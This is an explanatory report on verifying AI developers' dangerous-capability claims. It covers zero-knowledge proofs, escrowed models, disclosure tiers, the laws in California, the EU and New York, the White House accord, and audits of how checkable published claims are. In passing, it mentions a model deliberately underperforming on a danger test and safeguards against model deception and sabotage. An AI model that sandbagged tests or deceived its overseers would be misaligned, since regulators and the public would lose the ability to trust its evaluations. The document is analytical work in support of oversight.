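For the hacking test, the developer would first publish a commitment to the model's weights. It would convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. It would then run the model on each task and produce a proof that the committed weights gave the recorded answers. Another proof would show that the grading program marked 120 of the 200 tasks as solved. Readers could check these proofs without seeing the weights.

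Such a proof covers only the model's replies to the text it received. In a hacking task, much of that text comes from the machines under attack. The developer would also have to prove what those machines did, or readers would have to trust the developer's account.

Proofs for language models have become much faster since 2024, as three systems show.

| System | Model and number of parameters | Reported speed | Hides the weights? |
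|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one chip | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one chip | Yes |

The zkLLM timing comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also tests a lighter method. A reader can check a proof made with the lighter method in about 12 milliseconds, but the proof contains some of the model's weights.

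*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that price, a test with 200 short questions would cost about $13 to prove. Proving a hacking test that used 100 billion tokens would add about $1.6 million to the cost of running it, and probably more, because long texts take more work per token. Sable also can't keep a closed model's weights secret, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights.

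The conversion to whole numbers also changes the model slightly. Solberg found that the converted version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a sample of text. A proof that the converted model scored 60% doesn't establish that the original would score the same.

FlashProve, which Anthropic built, hides the weights and handles a much larger model. But according to Solberg, it works on passages of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. That could be enough for a multiple-choice answer but is far from enough for a hacking transcript. The trials of all three systems used models whose weights are public, so none proved a closed model's score on a danger test.

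Bugs in the software that checks a proof can let a false claim pass, even when the mathematics is sound. In 2026, Google published zero-knowledge proofs that it had very efficient designs for a quantum computation that could break a common kind of encryption, while keeping the designs secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how the security firm used bugs in the checking program to produce a valid proof that it had an even better design, though it had no such design. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

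In a danger test, the grader would be part of the program that the proof covers. If the grader made errors like those Liu found, the score would be wrong even though the proof was valid, and readers couldn't find the errors without the records.

### Tests that outsiders could replay later

Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, wants to combine these tools in a three-step plan so that the public can eventually repeat a developer's test. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026) points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that the model in a report is the one they are using, or that a transcript is complete.

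1. Every version of a model that a developer releases carries a hash as part of its name, and the developer runs it with software that gives repeatable answers.
2. The developer runs the tests for its model report inside an enclave, which makes a permanent record of the inputs and complete transcripts.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the model in escrow, with rules set in advance for its release. One possible trigger is that public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks.

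Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

A customer can save some questions and answers today, then ask the same questions with the same settings when the model comes out of escrow. If the answers differ, the developer was selling something other than the model it named. Researchers could also rerun the 200 hacking tasks and compare every transcript.

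Disclosure after three years would come too late to stop a dangerous release, but a developer that expects it has a reason to be honest now. The threat is weaker if the company cares little about what happens in three years or might not exist by then. Developers would also have to agree to give away an old model that competitors could still learn from, and whoever held the copy would become a target for thieves. The enclave could guarantee complete records only for runs inside it, so a developer could still try set-ups elsewhere and choose which one to record.

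A perfect replay would still repeat any flaw in the test. If 16 of the 200 tasks were impossible, an enclave would still sign the score of 60%, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm it, and a later rerun would reproduce it. The same would happen if the developer gave the model poor tools or if the model deliberately did badly. These methods prove what a computer calculated, but they can't prove that the tasks matched the threat or that the model performed at its best.

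How much these proofs help therefore depends on how many of the wrong reports come from lying, and they would change nothing if all of them came from weak tests. In the earlier example, where developers lied about half of their dangerous results and tests missed 20% of dangerous models, proofs that made lying impossible would cut the share of reassuring reports that are wrong from 13% to 4.8%.

### Matching the claim to the disclosure

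A developer that can't show its evidence could make a weaker claim. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed making this a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim, say exactly which system they tested and how, and place the claim in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
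| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | Full ordinary support for a conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, with a public explanation of why | Context only, not "below threshold" or "safe to release" |

In the hacking example, a developer that let nobody see its tasks or results could still report that it had run a test, but it couldn't use the test to argue that the model was below the threshold.

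The argument for the rule is what Vishwarupe and colleagues call an evidential inversion. A researcher who reports accuracy on a standard set of images usually releases the code, the weights and the test, although little depends on the result. Far more depends on a company's claim that a model poses no serious risk to society, yet outsiders often can't trace how the company reached it. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations, but Anthropic redacted key passages and independent researchers couldn't reproduce the safety findings.

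The pattern looks real, but the authors ranked claims by consequence and reproducibility using their own judgement, not a count of published claims. The pattern also has a partly innocent explanation, because the tests with the most at stake often involve the most dangerous material. That may excuse the secrecy, but the claims are still just as hard to check.

Vishwarupe and colleagues address the objection that some evidence is too dangerous to release. Their rule never requires public release, and they note that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in private. This is a good answer wherever a qualified panel exists. They also address the objection that laboratory tests can't predict behaviour in real use. Authors would have to state the test conditions, so readers could at least see how far the conclusion went beyond them.

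The proposal deals less fully with worries about biased or careless panels. It includes fixed terms for panel members, records of who opened each file, and a ban on reviewing recent collaborators. These precautions are sensible, but few people have the expertise, and many of those have worked with the companies. The first trial would also cover at most five papers a year, with each taking 40 to 60 hours of panel time.

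An invented example in the proposal shows how much would depend on the panel's standards. A developer tests a model on 2,400 dangerous prompts, with another AI model as the grader. The panel finds the "below threshold" claim adequately supported, but notes that the grader disagreed with most human graders about 8% of the time in a sample, and that the developer hadn't allowed for this. The same rate of disagreement in the hacking test would affect 16 tasks, more than the ten by which the model fell below the threshold. A reader who saw only the proposed label, "Confidentially Reviewed", wouldn't know about the problem.

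The hardest objection is that AI companies don't need a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy, and that regulators notice whether work has been peer reviewed. That may be true of research papers, but companies usually use model reports on their own websites to announce that a model is below a threshold, and NeurIPS has no say over those reports. Stricter rules could also lead companies to submit fewer safety papers. It is fair to reply that a company's refusal is informative, but readers would still have less evidence. The rule would have more effect if governments or large customers applied it to model reports.

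Restricted evidence still has some value, since even a bare conclusion is informative if the developer rarely lies. The better argument for the rule is the incentive it creates, because a developer that wants to say "below the threshold" would have to let somebody qualified look at the evidence.

That argument doesn't apply to warnings, but the rule as written also treats restricted evidence as insufficient for a claim that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers usually have less reason to invent such a claim, and ignoring a true one could be disastrous. Someone who discovers that a model can help build a weapon may be unable to show the evidence to anyone in time. Applying the rule only to reassuring claims would be safer.

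## What must developers publish, and how much of it can be checked?

Laws in California and the European Union already require AI developers to disclose some of their safety work, and a New York law will do the same from January 2027. Six large American companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. None of these rules gives the public per-task scores, complete transcripts or a version of the model to test.

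| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What officials or chosen reviewers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company's safety framework; summaries of its risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 | Shortened versions of the framework and model report, in some cases | The full framework and model report, with sample transcripts; model access for some evaluators |
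| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The same kinds of documents as in California | Disclosures and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | A plan for internal controls, due by 31 December | Auditors' findings, which go to a committee of the company's board |

### Summaries in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, which is the company's own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

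When these large developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. In the hacking example, a developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested the model's hacking skills, found them below its threshold and used no outside evaluators. Its framework would have to describe how it sets thresholds, but the law doesn't require it to publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the 200 scores. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the law sets no standard format and only encourages developers to follow the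 industry's best practice. Shen and colleagues found the same problem in rules on training data and call it a specification gap, because the required disclosures can't achieve the stated goal.

The law might not cover the hacking test. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Cyberattacks count only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, the definition leaves out a model that helps a human criminal break into a power company, unless the model also escapes someone's control.

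Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can't see that version, but an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely ran a weak test and reported it accurately probably hasn't broken the law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. If a false statement had a 20% chance of leading to one such fine, the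 fine alone would deter only lies worth less than $200,000 to the company. A major release is worth far more than that, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the risk to the company's reputation.

The duty to follow a published framework may be easier to enforce, because outsiders can compare the framework with what the company later does. But companies write their own frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break.

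Those grades measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more than its framework promises. They also date from before SB 53 took effect. A court can now fine companies for breaking a specific promise, which gives them a new reason to keep their frameworks vague.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This could make the leaks described earlier more likely, but the protection doesn't cover talking to a journalist. The employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a warning may lead to an investigation that readers of the model report never hear about.

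### Fuller reports for European officials

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still obey the Act and show that they do in some other way.

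The code calls for much more detail than California does. For each new model, the developer sends the AI Office a model report that explains its risk assessment and the results. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the developer from picking only reassuring examples, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If 5% of the transcripts in a test were faulty and an official noticed 80% of the faulty ones they read, the official would still have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong in five transcripts.

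The public receives much less. Developers have to publish shortened versions of the framework and the model report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if disclosed. They don't have to publish anything about a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

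The code comes closer than any of the American rules to giving outsiders model access. Developers agree to let an adequate number of independent evaluators test, for free, both the released model and the version with the fewest safeguards. They publish the criteria for choosing them and promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Someone who meets the criteria could, in principle, rerun a danger test without the refusals that ordinary customers get. But the developer still chooses among the applicants, and the code doesn't specify how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to answer that question.

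The AI Act also has larger penalties. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A fine that large could exceed the profit from an early launch, if the Commission were willing to impose it.

### New York and the White House

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so New York's law won't make developers publish more about their tests than California's already does.

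New York does add a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's power to make rules as broad. The office might use that power to specify what a summary must contain, which would avoid the main weakness of California's law without requiring a new statute. Illinois has also passed a law on frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

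The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it morally binding and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

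Each company promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But in the detailed account of its terms in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditors report to the board committee, and there is no duty to publish what they find. Their job is to check that the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which they could do without looking at the hacking score. A company's monitoring might work perfectly even if its danger tests were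 too easy.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to announce by that date how they would introduce the internal controls, and to have minimum standards for them by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The hiring deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside assessors by November.

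Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores are based on what companies had disclosed publicly, so a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security but didn't disclose it. Outsiders can't tell which. The study recommends that companies disclose how they keep such promises, in a form that others can verify, but the 2026 accord doesn't require this.

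### The first disputes

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with that rating, to prevent behaviour such as deception and sabotage. A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

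OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had clarified in the system card that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do that. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

Outsiders could take part in the first half of this argument because the framework and the system card were both public, so anyone could compare their wording. The second half depended on whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy, and outsiders had much less evidence about that. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this ability and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for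 completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it doesn't show what the new model could do.

The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. So a watchdog that finds a possible violation in public documents can't sue the company for a penalty under SB 53 or find out whether anyone else will.

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He had already announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which METR also examined.

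California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the alleged deception concerned the company's safety claims.

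These are allegations, and a court may reject them. But the case could reveal more than any model report, because a subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records, and some of those may become public if the case goes to trial. It could also show whether courts treat a company's general assurances about safety as statements of fact. However, the case arose after models had caused incidents, which is too late to help readers decide whether to believe a report on the day of a release.

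### Is it enough to tell the regulator?

Some people think reports to officials matter more than public detail. California's legislature partly took this view when it wrote SB 53. In its findings, it called timely incident reports to the government essential because they let officials respond to a new danger. It kept those reports out of public records, reasoning that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Beginning in 2027, the public will get a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

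A good argument for this approach is that a regulator can see the dangerous tasks and the transcripts showing how to solve them without revealing them to criminals. It can also demand more records and impose a fine, while a member of the public who spots a problem can only complain. Readers who never see the confidential reports could still benefit, because the prospect of an official inspection might deter some developers from lying.

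But this works only if officials receive enough to catch a lie. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An official can check a summary that concludes "low risk" little better than an outsider can check a model report. The European code is better here because the AI Office receives full reports and can ask for more samples.

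Regulators also miss things. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests for years, and researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The Midas Project's complaint likewise came from people reading public documents.

Public detail is also better than confidential access for finding weak tests. It takes an expert to judge whether 200 hacking tasks match the threat, and a small government office may have nobody who can judge tests in virology, hacking and statistics. Academics who read a published method can supply that expertise for free. Ho and Berg used public information when they noticed that a threshold might be impossible to reach. Regulators can more easily catch false records, so a good law would probably require developers to publish detailed methods and give regulators confidential access to the records behind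 them.

### Counting the claims that outsiders can check

Several studies have tried to measure how much of what developers publish can be checked. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury graded the claims on six points and found 21%, or about 13, directly verifiable. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to the material needed for checking.

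A developer can fix ambiguous wording by adding a sentence and an incomplete description by adding a page, but giving outsiders access to the test may be expensive or dangerous. The audit therefore suggests that developers could make some claims checkable without revealing any secrets.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The audit also sampled only about four claims per document, while a long system card contains hundreds. Picking benchmark scores would give a very different result from picking sentences about safety.

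A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, had a more favourable result. Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models under common conditions. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the remaining 42% or so in between.

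Safety claims did worst, with only 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. This fits the evidential inversion that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, in which the claims with the most at stake are the hardest to check.

Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. This is almost exactly the range for 412 independent claims. But the claims came from 92 documents, four to five from each, and claims from the same document are probably similarly well supported because some authors are more careful than others. If so, the true uncertainty is larger.

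The choice of documents matters more, because the results may not apply to the long system cards that the leading companies publish with their closed models. HELM's reports come from independent testers, and many model cards on Hugging Face describe open models from small teams.

Neither study's headline figure separates out claims about dangerous capabilities. Mahule's safety category is the closest, but it can include claims about offensive language or refusals, which have little to do with whether a model can help build a weapon. So neither 21% nor 26% can be taken as the share of developers' claims about dangerous capabilities that outsiders can check. That share might well be lower, because tests of dangerous capabilities are more likely to be private.

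### Missing settings in 102,000 results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects public test results, puts them into a common format and flags missing information. It covered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

They first checked whether each entry gave the basic settings needed to rerun the test. An entry is one model's result on one benchmark with one type of score. For most tests they required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also required the scaffold, the plan for running the test, and its limits. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. No entry for an agent test gave the plan or the limits.

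In 180 cases where developers and independent testers had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the independent testers' contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The tester may have disclosed a missing setting somewhere the system didn't capture it, such as the appendix of a long report. A missing setting may also matter little, as in Epoch AI's trials with different instructions and temperatures. But an entry with both settings can still be impossible to reproduce if nobody knows which checkpoint was tested or if the questions are private.

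The researchers also measured how fully each benchmark was documented, using a list of 28 items such as its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had about three of them (10.7%). This low score may partly reflect a gap in the database that supplied much of the information, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record there and the median benchmark probably did not.

Organisations rarely replicated each other's results. For 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The share of results that came only from developers was 15.1% for agent tests, 12.5% for general tests and 0.8% for safety tests, so the single source was usually an independent tester. But the collection includes only public results, and many danger tests are private, so the 0.8% figure doesn't show that independent testers have covered those.

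Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measurement. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5%. The share was much lower, at 7.2%, among all combinations of model and benchmark with results from more than one party. The 51.9% comes from a small and unusual set, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a typical published score would fail a rerun.

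The threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model has an even chance of passing a fifth of its tasks, as in the earlier example, two identical runs would differ by more than five percentage points about 2% of the time on a test with 200 tasks and about 26% of the time on one with 50. Some of the 94 disagreements could therefore be due to chance on small tests that everyone ran correctly.

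### Forty points out of a hundred

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project based mainly at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models, from training data to how people use the models after release. In the 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

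The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the 18-point fall doesn't show that the same companies became that much more secretive. A high score doesn't prove safety or accuracy either. A company can earn points by disclosing where its training data came from, which is useful but doesn't help anyone check a hacking test.

### Why the percentages differ

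The four projects measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Claims that a reader could check with the released information | 21% of 61 |
| Mahule | Claims with good support in model cards and HELM reports | 38.1% of 412 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Results published with the basic settings for a rerun | 3.5% of 50,461 |
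| Transparency Index (2025) | Indicators on which a company disclosed enough | About 40 of 100, on average |

The same claim could meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60% of 200 private biology questions correctly, and gives the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. The result would count as reproducible in Evaluation Cards, but outsiders couldn't check it without the questions. If the developer instead used a public test and a model that anyone can buy, but left out the temperature, the entry would count as incomplete even though an outsider could probably rerun the test and get a similar score.

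These percentages measure how many claims outsiders can check, not how honest developers are. If a developer reported 60% on a public test and everyone else got 75%, the claim would be verifiable but wrong. Chaudhury's 21% means that readers would have to take the other 79% of claims on trust, though those claims may still be true.

A company could also raise its percentage of verifiable claims without telling readers anything important. If a report contains ten claims about danger that nobody can check, adding ten easily checked claims about price, speed and supported languages would raise the percentage from 0% to 50%. An audit that focused on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem. The STREAM comparison came closest to this, but it graded only how well three companies had described their chemical and biological tests.
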